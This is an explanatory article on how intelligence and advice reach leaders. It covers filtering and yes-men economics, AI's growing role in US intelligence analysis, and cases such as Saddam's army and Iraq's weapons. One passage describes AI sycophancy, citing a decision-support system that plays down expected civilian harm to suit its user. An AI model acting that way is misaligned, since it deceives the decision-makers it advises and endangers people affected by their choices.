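# AI advice to political and military leaders: information filtering, yes-men and flawed judgement

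## How does information reach a leader, and where does AI come in?

Presidents, prime ministers and senior commanders make decisions about war and crises from evidence they have almost never seen for themselves. They rely on reports that pass through many people, each of whom selects, softens or summarises the information. This process is called information filtering. Much of it is ordinary compression, but some of it is the yes-man effect, in which a subordinate shifts a report towards what the superior seems to believe, out of motives ranging from fear to ambition. Since the early 2020s, intelligence agencies and armed forces have given part of this filtering work to AI systems, mainly the kind behind chatbots.

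### From a source to a decision

Much of the American process is public, so we can follow an invented report through it. Suppose that a mechanic at a foreign air base near a disputed border tells a friend that the commander has cancelled all leave and that fuel lorries have come three nights in a row, probably for the spring exercise. The friend passes this on to an American intelligence officer. The mechanic is wrong about the exercise, and the air force is actually preparing to attack.

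The first filter applies before the mechanic speaks. *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's official account, says that policymakers from the president down set the priorities that guide what the agencies collect. If nobody in the White House has asked about this border, there may be no officer nearby to hear his story.

An officer on the scene hears the information second-hand, or in other cases third- or fourth-hand. The officer judges whether the friend is honest and whether a mechanic would know, and may decide not to file a report. If the officer does file one, a translator chooses the English words and other staff put the report into a standard form. The word "probably" and the detail about leave can both disappear at this stage. The result is still raw intelligence, which nobody has examined thoroughly.

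Analysts then read the report alongside satellite images, intercepted calls and newspapers, and write finished intelligence, which assesses what is happening and what it means for the United States. They can leave out the mechanic's story because one unconfirmed source is weak evidence, or reduce it to a remark that activity at the base is normal for the season. Reports that contradict the accepted picture tend to need stronger evidence than reports that agree with it. Expertise does not always prevent mistakes. In the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert, who knew only solid-fuel rockets, held that the liquid-fuel V-2 on a German test stand could not be a rocket.

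An analyst's superiors can reword an assessment before it goes out or withdraw it years later. In February 2026 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 finished reports from the previous decade. The CIA (2026) announced that the reports had failed to be independent of political considerations. Such an order can remove bias or an unwelcome finding, and the announcement alone does not show which this one did.

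Most finished reports never reach the president. A selection does, in the President's Daily Brief. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how the CIA produced the brief around 1995. The staff met early in the morning, a full day before delivery. Briefers who had just seen the document's few senior readers described what had interested them. The staff compared this with new secret material and the morning's newspapers, then asked offices for items until late afternoon. By 8 p.m. a draft was ready for the CIA's head of analysis and its director. Editing continued overnight, and the brief was ready by 5.30 a.m. William Webster, director under the first President Bush, read the draft before going to bed and caught up on later changes during the morning drive.

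This is the hardest stage for the mechanic's story to get through. It has to win a place in about a dozen pages, and an editor the analyst has never met can shorten it at three in the morning. From the briefers' feedback, the staff learn what the president needs and also what the president does not care to read about. The circulation list also affects the wording. George H.W. Bush, who had once run the CIA, let only about six senior officials see the brief because he believed writers would hold back their frankest assessments if they expected photocopies to circulate.

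Someone then has to present the document. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and Scowcroft's deputy, Robert Gates, often questioned the briefers before the president saw them, and often disagreed with the items. Bush then read the text with a briefer in the room. A briefer can dwell on one item, hurry past another, or answer a question about fuel lorries with more confidence than the text supports. Bill Clinton for a time took the document away to read during the day, which removed that influence but also the chance to ask what a phrase meant.

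Leaders also receive policy options, which reach them by a separate route. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the National Security Council as a system in which options flow up to the president and decisions flow down. Working-level committees draft the options. A committee of deputies considers them before passing them on, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching exercise *Dispute in the East China Sea in 2016 (NSC)*, and cabinet members review the result. Jim Thompson, a former director on the council under Presidents Obama and Biden, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council’s Decision-Making Process* that agencies can in effect veto whatever threatens their interests, so the president often sees only minor variations on existing policy. Thompson is arguing for reform, and the system does leave room for dissent.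 The Council on Foreign Relations says its goal is either consensus or a clear account of why there is none. Still, a warning can reach the president intact and have no effect because a lower committee has already dropped the option needed to act on it.

The leader decides or asks for more information, which sends the agencies back to collecting. Partly because of this loop, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) treats analysis and decision as processes that affect each other rather than simply following in order.

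A leader could hardly do without a filter. Eighteen American organisations make up the intelligence community, and the president may have half an hour a day for what they produce. In 1961 the Kennedy White House felt overwhelmed by overlapping intelligence publications, yet still feared missing something critical. Kennedy's military aide, Chester Clifton, asked the CIA for a single document containing everything worth the president's attention, ideally small enough for a breast pocket. Today's brief grew out of that request. Junior staff can face the same problem. During a brief spell as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read all the analyses relevant to the job.

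A Senate committee cited by Betts found that decision makers' preference for the latest raw data over refined analysis contributed to an intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Some filtering is therefore unavoidable, but which details go missing varies, as does whether anyone further up can recover them. A second channel helps. For decades the State Department's own *Morning Summary* provided one, and several senior officials preferred it to the daily brief because it was more provocative. Secretary of State Colin Powell ended it in 2001 as superfluous.

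### Never told, or told and unmoved

A leader may act on a false picture because nobody in the government knew better. But often somebody did, and the information went astray in one of two ways.

A transmission failure occurs when accurate information exists in the organisation but does not reach the leader. In the invented case, the officer reports the cancelled leave and an analyst sees what it means, but an editor cuts the passage overnight to make room for a trade dispute. The president reads about a spring exercise, so he or she leaves the allied aircraft parked in rows.

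A failure of reception occurs when accurate information reaches the leader, who discounts or ignores it. This time the brief is complete and includes the analysts' judgement that an attack is likely within days. The president, who has met the other country's prime minister and considers him a bluffer, disregards the warning, so the aircraft stay where they are.

The two look the same from outside. Betts puts most of the blame on the second. He argues that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that the major failures come more from leaders' psychology than from analysts missing the relevant data.

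The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Treverton remarks that the daily brief also lets intelligence chiefs say afterwards that they gave a warning. If that warning was in the last line of the last item, and so hedged that no reader would have acted on it, it seems fairer to call this a failure of transmission, even though the president received the words. A warning placed last can still be noticed. In August 1991, the final item in the brief was the CIA's view that a coup attempt in the Soviet Union was very likely. Bush asked Gates whether to take it seriously. Gates said yes and explained why, and the attempt came within days.

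Leaders are sometimes right to dismiss a forecast. Bush once bet a briefer an ice cream cone that the CIA was wrong to expect Daniel Ortega to beat Violeta Chamorro in Nicaragua's election. Chamorro won, and the briefer brought him the ice cream the next day. Scowcroft observed that leaders accept reported facts more or less completely and interpretations a little less readily, but often treat predictions as just one opinion among others. That habit is sensible, though it will occasionally lead them to dismiss a correct warning.

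The distinction matters because a better channel can fix a failure to deliver a warning, but it does not help when a leader has read the warning and does not believe it.

### The four roles of AI

A large language model is an AI system that answers questions and drafts documents. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. It reads far faster than any analyst and writes fluently on almost any subject, but its fluency is no guide to its accuracy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that these models can present false information with confidence and invent justifications for it.

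In its simplest role, AI summarises what people have collected. Fortune (2024) reported that by 2024 the CIA had a tool that wrote annotated summaries of open-source material and let analysts ask a chatbot follow-up questions. William Burns, then the agency's director, credited better models with helping analysts digest the mass of open sources, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Because this summarising happens early in the path to a leader, later readers will not know to ask for anything the summary omits.

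An AI analyst goes further and judges what the material means. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He added that they would not do the analysts' thinking. That is hard to reconcile with helping to draft key judgments, because those are the sentences a hurried reader reads, and a first draft sets the starting point for everyone who edits it. The CIA has already used AI to produce a complete intelligence report, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes as written with no human involvement.

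As an adviser, the model recommends what to do. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) imagines such a system with a seat at the National Security Council, where members would weigh its advice alongside other advice. Its output would go straight to them without passing through editors and committees, and they could discount it as freely as they discount anyone else's. The term "AI adviser" is often used more broadly for any AI system that summarises evidence, assesses it or recommends action to a decision-maker.

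Finally, a model can simulate an adversary. The Star also reported that CIA analysts can question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) defines an AI-powered adversary as a system that simulates, at a basic level, how a state makes decisions, by modelling its objectives, institutions and thresholds for escalation (a move to more intense conflict). The same software can fill more than one role. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory in Maryland, announced exercises in which AI agents serve as both advisers and enemy leaders. A simulated president's answers are guesses about behaviour, but a reader higher up the reporting chain may mistake them for evidence once a summary quotes them.

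All of these systems give information or advice to a person. None is an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack a target without further human action. They most resemble military decision support systems, software that processes data and offers assessments or options to a commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. They doubt that this distinction protects as much as it appears to, because the software has already framed the choice by the time a human authorises a strike. They are writing about targeting, but a president choosing from a list of options is in much the same position.

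Sycophancy and automation bias can undermine AI advice even when the underlying evidence is sound. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to favour the user's stated or implied view over the best-supported one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it gets worse in a fast-moving operation.

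Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated adviser, human or machine, puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent on a hundred occasions, attacks should follow on about seventy of them.

The subject is pressing in late 2026 because AI is starting to carry information to leaders just as the human channel has weakened. *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the CIA has stopped co-writing the joint assessments that merge the agencies' views, and that some analysts avoid conclusions at odds with the White House for fear of retaliation. The CIA says it participates fully, and the office of the director of national intelligence says the number of assessments is close to its historic trend. That office leads the President's Daily Brief. Ruberry (2026) reported in October, in *Trump unveils AI task force*,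 that its director also co-heads the White House's new task force on AI. The CIA expects to have AI coworkers in all its analytic platforms within two years.

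## Why do subordinates tell leaders what they want to hear?

Fear and ambition are the obvious reasons, but economists have used small mathematical models to show that a leader can get a distorted account even when everyone in the organisation acts reasonably. The cause of the distortion differs between models, so a remedy that works against one cause can be useless against another.

### A boss who cannot check the answer

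*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) presents the classic economic model. A boss hires a worker to estimate something, such as how long a war would last. The boss cannot see how much effort the worker puts in, but would like to pay more for a careful estimate than for a careless one. Nobody will know the true answer before the worker is paid, so the boss pays according to how close the report comes to the boss's own rough view.

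This works fairly well if the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. Both are estimating the same thing, so a worker with better evidence tends to give an estimate closer to the boss's. It stops working well when the worker can guess the boss's estimate.

A simplified example shows how strong the pull is. Suppose the worker's evidence about how long the war will last, s, has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, which stands for a typical error of 40 days. The boss's view, b, is less accurate, with a variance of 4, or a typical error of 80 days. The worker's guess at the boss's view, h, misses it with a variance of 1, or typically by 40 days. Neither person has any other information about the war's length.

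The worker wants the report to land as near b as possible and has two clues to where b lies. The evidence is a poor clue, because it differs from b by the worker's error and the boss's error together, which gives a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The guess differs from b by a variance of only 1. The best combination gives each clue a weight in inverse proportion to its variance, so the report is

w·h + (1 − w)·s, where w = (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 5/6.

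If the evidence says the war will last 100 days and the boss seems to expect 10, the report says 25.

Even a worker who cared only about the truth could reasonably move some way towards the boss's view, because that view is evidence too. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, note that people conform partly because they cannot ignore the information in a superior's instruction. But a truth-seeking worker would put only one-sixth of the weight on the boss's guess and five-sixths on the other evidence, and would report 85 days. The drop from 85 to 25 is due to the way the boss pays.

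A boss who knows the formula can try to work backwards from the report to the worker's original figure. The boss knows b but not exactly what the worker guessed it to be, so the boss uses b in place of the guess, subtracting five-sixths of b from the report and multiplying the remainder by six. If the boss expects 10 days, as the worker guessed, this gives back the original 100. If the boss expects 20, it gives 50, and if the boss expects 30, it gives zero. Each day by which the worker misjudged the boss puts the recovered figure off by five days.

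Without a worker, the boss would typically be wrong by 80 days. A plain report of the evidence would cut that to about 36. The slanted report, even when corrected as well as possible, cuts it only to about 74, so the boss learns very little from it. Basing the worker's pay on the corrected figure does not help, because that figure matches the boss's view in exactly the cases where the raw report does. The worker still does best by reporting 25.

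The boss can stop paying for agreement. A worker on a flat salary has no reason to slant the report, but also no reason to work hard on the evidence. Prendergast shows that a firm may sensibly accept this and give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The firm may lose less effort than it seems, because incentive pay motivates workers less when they can guess the boss's view. Suppose the worker slacks, so that the variance of the evidence rises from 1 to 4. Without a guess, the average squared gap between the report and the boss's view would grow from 5 to 8, and the worker's pay would suffer. With a guess, the gap grows only from 0.83 to 0.89, so pay would suffer much less. The same arithmetic would apply to any adviser, human or machine, whose reward depended on the boss's agreement.

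Prendergast also expects that the desire to conform will make decisions more centralised. This fits the example, in which the boss ends up relying almost entirely on his or her initial view.

Another remedy is for leaders to keep their opinions secret. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a boss who reveals an opinion before the work begins loses all power to reward effort, since the worker can just repeat the opinion. It follows that the boss should stay silent until the last possible moment and, as far as teamwork allows, stop the workers from comparing notes. This is good advice for the chair of a meeting, but it is harder for a president to follow because he or she has usually spent a year sharing opinions with voters.

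Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that a boss has to choose between effort and honesty. They show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both. In the worked example, the boss might do this by asking for two numbers, the evidence and the guess about the boss, and paying according to how close their weighted blend comes to b. The worker would then lose nothing by stating both truthfully. This is a serious mathematical objection, but it is less persuasive as a guide to government, because a leader's favour is not a contract and few officials would want to put in writing what they suppose the president believes.

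The model applies best where the truth comes out late or never. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that this makes yes-men mainly a problem of government, since a firm that relies on them loses money and tends to go bankrupt. Block may put too much faith in bankruptcy as a check, but the point about feedback is sound. Where outcomes are visible, a supervisor can reward accuracy and doesn't need to judge advice against their own opinion. A supervisor can check a forecast of an attack by Friday on Saturday morning, but nobody may ever be able to check a judgement that a threat would have prevented the attack.

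It may help to have one person use a report and another judge its writer. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, recommends this separation, arguing that an engineer who reports to an independent quality office faces different incentives from one who reports to the manager writing the performance review. The independent judge still needs something to judge the writer by, and the separation fails if the judge also adopts the leader's opinion.

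A leader who rewards dissent for its own sake could end up with officials who contradict sound judgements to look talented. Kim and Ryu describe people who disobey for this reason, which can happen when only the person disobeying knows how good their information is.

### Five layers of staff

Prendergast's worker reports directly to the person who decides, but a government has many levels of bosses. In the 1960s Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, economists who studied bureaucracy, drew attention to what happens to information in such a chain.

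Suppose that five layers of staff separate a field officer from the president, and that each layer passes on 80 per cent of the bad news it receives. Nobody in the chain is behaving outrageously, but only about a third of the bad news (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) reaches the president. If good and bad news are equally common at the bottom and all the good news gets through, bad news makes up about a quarter of what the president reads.

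Softening accumulates in the same way. If the original estimate is 100 days and each layer moves it a fifth of the remaining distance towards the president's supposed figure of 10, the successive drafts give 82, 68, 56, 47 and 39 days. Each change would look like an ordinary edit to anyone comparing two consecutive drafts.

A president who knows these rates can allow for them on average but cannot tell which warnings failed to reach the top. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone at the bottom holds a serious warning, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to about 14 per cent.

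The 33 per cent figure is based on each layer filtering independently, and it probably overstates the loss in many real chains. If all five layers object to the same fifth of the bad news, the first removes it and the others cut nothing more, so 80 per cent gets through. Less than 33 per cent can get through if each layer cuts a larger share than the last because it is closer to the leader.

The direct remedy is to remove layers, since 51 per cent of the bad news arrives with three layers instead of five. Adding a second channel works slightly better and doesn't require removing anyone. If two separate five-layer chains fail independently, each item has a 55 per cent chance of arriving through at least one of them. This is the case for a rival publication like the State Department's old *Morning Summary*. The benefit shrinks if the writers in both chains are trying to please the same president.

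Closer supervision can make subordinates less candid. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. Studies of company projects found a similar problem, according to *Are 'Yes Men' Killing Your Company's Projects?*, a summary of the research by the business association CBIA. Auditors' questions made project staff defensive, so the auditors dug harder and the staff misreported more. Subordinates were also less inclined to report accurately when the project's leader seemed more powerful. Company projects are very different from war cabinets, but it is hard to see why the effect would be weaker where the leader has more power.

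Real bosses with yes-men rarely hide their opinions, which Prendergast's model leaves out. The chain of bosses may also explain why. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they are thinking of their own superiors, who will wonder about a manager whose staff all disagree with him or her. A manager who expects this has good reason to let the staff know his or her opinion in advance. Managers at each level then seek agreement from their staff so that they can show it to their own superiors.

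The distortion can also grow over time. Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a dictator who sets a target path for something like grain production and makes corrections based on the shortfall that advisers report. Random shocks such as bad weather and strikes keep pushing the country off the path. The advisers conceal part of each shortfall, and the model assumes that what they conceal never shrinks.

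An official who understates a problem to a dictator has to keep understating it by at least as much. Suppose the harvest comes in 10 below plan and the official reports 3 below. If the next harvest is also 10 below and the official tells the truth, the dictator sees a sudden fall of 7 with no drought to explain it, and concludes that the official is incompetent. In the model, control works for between a few months and a year and then decays over many years, while the dictator still believes that the government is doing reasonably well.

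Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. A single series over a dozen or so years is too little evidence to establish that this mechanism caused the decline, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about concealment. When advisers in the model can retract small lies by passing off the corrections as normal fluctuations, the system becomes more stable. That suggests making it safer for officials to correct old figures, through an amnesty or by rotating them often enough that newcomers can blame their predecessors.

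### Loyal advisers and able ones

Leaders also choose their advisers, and dictators in particular often pass over the best candidates. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains that an adviser clever enough to see that the dictator is in danger can also see when it would be better to change sides. Gehlbach, a political scientist who has built on their work, describes the paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

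Whereas the 2011 paper dealt with a single contest, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, place the same dilemma inside a long struggle for power. In each round the dictator is either vulnerable or safe and does not know which. A safe policy prevents an overthrow but reduces the dictator's payoff, while a risky policy avoids that loss but is fatal if the dictator is vulnerable. The adviser receives a signal about the danger, and the adviser's competence is the probability that the signal is right. An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect a wage, or conceal it and hope for a reward from the opposition. A dictator who survives anyway discovers the deceit and punishes the adviser.

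Suppose the dictator is vulnerable one time in four, and the punishment for treachery is equivalent to losing three times the adviser's wage. An adviser whose signals are right 95 per cent of the time, and who sees danger, can be 86 per cent sure that it is real, and will change sides for any reward above 1.6 times the wage. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time can be only 44 per cent sure after the same signal, so the reward has to exceed 6.1 times the wage.

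In the last case, the opposition's rewards average twice the wage and follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rare. The dictator falls in 12 per cent of contests with the able adviser and 8 per cent with the mediocre one. But the mediocre adviser raises more alarms, many of them false, and so drives the dictator into the burdensome safe policy 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the able adviser.

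Egorov and Sonin prove that the more a dictator stands to lose, the less competent an adviser he or she appoints. A dictator who could retire quietly after losing office might accept the extra danger of a competent adviser in return for better policy, but one who expects to be executed will not.

Repression gives a ruler more to fear from losing power. After each contest, the winner decides whether to spare or kill the loser. Killing the loser makes another challenge less likely in the next round, but it also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals, and later victors will not spare someone who would have them killed after a comeback. A ruler who has repressed opponents therefore chooses less competent but more loyal advisers, and gets worse advice. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says this bad advice creates new problems, which make the leader more paranoid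 and even more repressive.

Some autocracies can avoid this. The practice of killing every defeated rival can always persist, because a ruler who expects no mercy gains nothing by showing any. Under some conditions the practice of sparing rivals can persist too, and losing power is then safe enough for rulers to employ able people. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once.

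Appointing a loyal mediocrity makes the dictator safer in the contest for power, so the disasters must come from other decisions, such as whether to start a war, where no one is plotting and only competence matters. Egorov and Sonin accept this, and attribute choices such as Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to an inner circle that failed to warn of the consequences, rather than to treason. But this explanation goes beyond what the equations in their model establish.

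In the model, these advisers never flatter anybody, although Egorov calls them yes-men. They mostly report honestly what little they can see. Better communication could help when an able adviser conceals a danger, but not when a loyal one misses it, because then nobody close to the leader has the accurate information.

Dictators have less reason to fear competent staff when rules let a defeated leader live in safety or limit time in office. Egorov credits the ten-year terms of China's previous three presidents with letting each new leader start afresh. A council also helps. In a version of the model with two advisers, a plot succeeds only if both conceal the danger, so each is less willing to risk it alone and the dictator can appoint abler people. By the same reasoning, an elected leader, who usually faces nothing worse than retirement, has less cause to fear clever subordinates. If such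 a leader still prefers loyalists, there is probably another reason.

This is a sketch of a mechanism. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called the 2011 version a "toy model" and compared it to the toy atoms of school physics, which convey the idea but can't be used to make precise forecasts.

### Advisers who mean well

An adviser who isn't afraid of losing their job and isn't considering treason may still slant the truth to get the leader to act.

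Economists usually start from a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, in which the adviser and the leader want somewhat different decisions. As McEntire summarises it, the advice becomes vaguer as their wishes diverge, until the leader does best to ignore it. In the textbook version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An adviser who wants the leader to choose a number 0.1 above the truth can credibly convey only whether the truth is above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the adviser can credibly convey nothing. The obvious remedy is to pick advisers whose aims are close to the leader's.

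Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, show that advice can fail even when the adviser values every plan exactly as the leader does. In their model, the two differ only over doing nothing, which has some value to the leader and none to the adviser.

Their example has two plans. Plan A is worth either 1 or 7, and plan B either 4 or 6, with each plan's two values equally likely. The adviser knows the actual values, but the leader knows only the odds. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the leader.

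Suppose the adviser always recommends the better plan. If the adviser recommends A, the leader can infer that A is worth 7 and accepts. If the adviser recommends B, the leader can infer only that B is worth 4 or 6, which averages 5, and so prefers doing nothing to following this honest advice.

The adviser can get B accepted only by recommending it less often. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, the adviser recommends A one time in three, despite knowing that B is better. B is then recommended in fewer of its weaker cases, which raises its average value when recommended to exactly 5.2. The leader now accepts B one time in four and A every time. At those odds, the adviser has no reason to change behaviour, because a certain 1 from A is worth the same as a one-in-four chance of 4 from B.

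Che and colleagues call this pandering. The adviser favours A, even though B has the higher average value (5 against 4), because A looks better once somebody has recommended it. In the same way, a staff that fears the president will decide to wait may propose a bold plan even though it knows a steadier one is better.

Pandering leaves the leader with an average value of 5.75, compared with 6 if the adviser were always honest and the leader always accepted the recommendation. The leader would be better off if doing nothing were worth less, because the adviser can be honest when its value is 5 or lower. When its value is above 5.5, advice has no influence and the leader always does nothing.

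Keeping the leader's opinion secret helps against Prendergast's problem but does little here, because the adviser can pander using only the public facts about the options. Che and colleagues find that whenever the advice involves pandering, the leader does better to hand the whole decision to the adviser, which restores the average to 6 in the example. A suitably chosen intermediary who hears the adviser and then decides can do at least as well. Leaders delegate many decisions this way, but a president could hardly delegate a choice between attacking and waiting, least of all to a staff that sees no value in waiting.

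## How far have filtering and yes-men caused real disasters?

The economists' models show how an organisation can mislead its leader, but not how often it happens. Four decisions from the past quarter-century give a partial test. Saddam Hussein before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Vladimir Putin before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 seem to have been misled mainly because people below them knew better and kept quiet. Donald Trump's decision to attack Iran in February 2026 looks more like a failure to heed warnings, since the main ones reached him. The American and British mistake about Iraq's weapons is harder to classify, because most of the analysts were wrong too and the official inquiries disagree about whether politics contributed to their error.

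### Saddam Hussein's army

The best record of what Saddam heard is the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study. After the regime fell, its researchers interviewed dozens of Iraqi commanders and officials and drew on nearly 700 of almost 600,000 captured files.

Many Iraqi officers knew that their forces were in poor shape. In December 1995 Raad Hamdani, who later commanded a Republican Guard corps, told a military conference that the gap with the Americans was growing and that Iraq should switch from heavy armour to guerrilla war. Saddam, who was in the audience, accused him of thinking like an American. The other speakers, who had planned to say something similar, changed their presentations. About two days later the air force was due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training. It reported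 instead that its capability would increase.

The officers had good reason to be afraid. In 1982, during the war with Iran, Saddam had asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily. The next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. A brigadier general spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. In December 2002, three months before the invasion, some senior Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about the army's readiness, but his secretary stopped them on the way in and said, "You must make him happy," and they lied again.

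People lied to Saddam even about broken-down lorries. In 2000 he told his son Qusay to deal with about seventy military vehicles that would not move. Mechanics took the money and repainted the vehicles, but when Qusay's staff sent drivers to move them across the vehicle park, none of the vehicles would start. Qusay ordered that nobody tell his father, because he had already reported the vehicles as working. Similarly, in Putkaradze's model, an official who has hidden a shortfall once has to keep hiding it.

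During the invasion, a military adviser went to inspect 30,000 militiamen whom local officials had described as ready, and could not find even a tenth of them. A party militia commander in central Baghdad was astonished to meet an American tank because he had no idea any were near the city.

So accurate information existed but did not reach Saddam. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that the truth would have saved him. He thought that a coup was the greatest danger he faced, that France and Russia would restrain Washington, and that the Americans could not bear casualties. He had forbidden his intelligence services to analyse America from the press, saying that this was his own specialty. In 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, the army's chief of staff told him that war with America was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before the general had finished,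 and later dismissed him. Officers had seen what happened to people who reported accurately, so his refusal to listen led them to withhold information in 2003.

Officers below Saddam also knew less than these stories suggest. They knew the army was weak, but most expected a long air campaign first. The chief of staff in 2003 later said that no Iraqi leader had believed the Americans would reach Baghdad.

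Most of this testimony comes from defeated men who had good reason to blame a deposed dictator. In several of his own stories, Hamdani is the one who tells the truth, although the researchers, who interviewed him for more than 20 hours, judged him honest. The captured records are better evidence because they were made at the time of the events. In one recording, a Republican Guard commander reviewing the 1991 Gulf War boasts that his deployments had made America's nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles useless, but the Americans had not deployed any.

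### Iraq's missing weapons

George W. Bush and Tony Blair were told about weapons that Saddam no longer had, at a time when Saddam himself was hearing about weapons that his scientists could not build. American intelligence agencies told Bush that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and held biological weapons, mobile production plants and chemical stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to Proto Thema's *Σε αντίθεση με το Ιράκ, τώρα οι μυστικές υπηρεσίες των ΗΠΑ προέβλεψαν*, a Greek summary of an article in The Atlantic.

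Some people lower down had doubts, though, and not all of those doubts reached the top. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that the nuclear programme had restarted. The claim about mobile plants rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, and German intelligence gave the Americans almost no access to him. Some CIA officers suspected that he was making it up, but the commission found that the agency had not passed their doubts to Colin Powell before he used the claim at the United Nations. In London, defence intelligence specialists objected that the government's public dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. Their superiors overruled them, relying on a new secret report that the specialists could not see. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, later withdrew that report.

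The inquiries differ over whether political pressure changed the analysis. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Three Democratic members objected that this left out a good deal, citing the CIA's ombudsman, who had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Analysts also told the 2005 commission that pressure had never altered a judgement, but the commission added that they worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt. Its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence.

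In Britain, Lord Hutton concluded in 2004 that Tony Blair's wish for a strong dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction might have subconsciously influenced the intelligence chiefs who approved the wording. Later that year, Lord Butler found that the dossier left out warnings in the secret assessments about how thin the evidence was, but he found no deliberate distortion. Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the text. He also found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that nobody had seriously examined whether Iraq might have no such weapons.

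This disagreement arises partly because the inquiries counted different things as pressure. An analyst who is ordered to change a judgement can testify to it. But the worker in Prendergast's model slants a report without being asked, and might sincerely deny having felt any pressure. Asking analysts whether they were pressured is therefore a poor test for the yes-man effect. However, a wish to please Bush or Blair can't explain why French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq held banned weapons, since their governments opposed the war.

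The commission's criticism of the President's Daily Brief is easier to connect with filtering. The commission found that the brief's items on Iraq were more alarmist and less nuanced than the agencies' formal estimate, with headlines written to catch the eye. A theory in which staff only soften bad news would not explain this distortion, because it made the news more alarming.

### Putin and Ukraine

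Putin sent his army into Ukraine in February 2022, apparently expecting a short campaign. The Kremlin's archives remain closed and nobody has interviewed his generals at length, so the claim that yes-men misled him relies heavily on what Western governments have chosen to say.

In March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about how badly the army was doing because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said much the same the next day. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that the Americans did not understand how Putin made decisions. Neither government published its evidence, and both were arming Ukraine and stood to gain if Putin distrusted his generals. But both had correctly predicted the invasion when many others doubted it, which makes their claims somewhat more credible. A bigger problem is that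 both statements described the first weeks of the war, not the decision to start it.

The Washington Post reported on that decision in August 2022, relying largely on Ukrainian and Western security officials. It said the FSB, the Russian security service responsible for Ukraine, had polls suggesting that many Ukrainians would resist, yet assured the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would soon fall. If that is right, it is a clear case of an agency failing to pass on what it knew.

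Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian television showed Putin questioning his security council. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, began to suggest giving the West a last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing two Ukrainian regions, which was not what Putin had asked about. The footage is evidence that doesn't depend on Western intelligence. It shows how frightened a senior adviser could be, but not what he knew.

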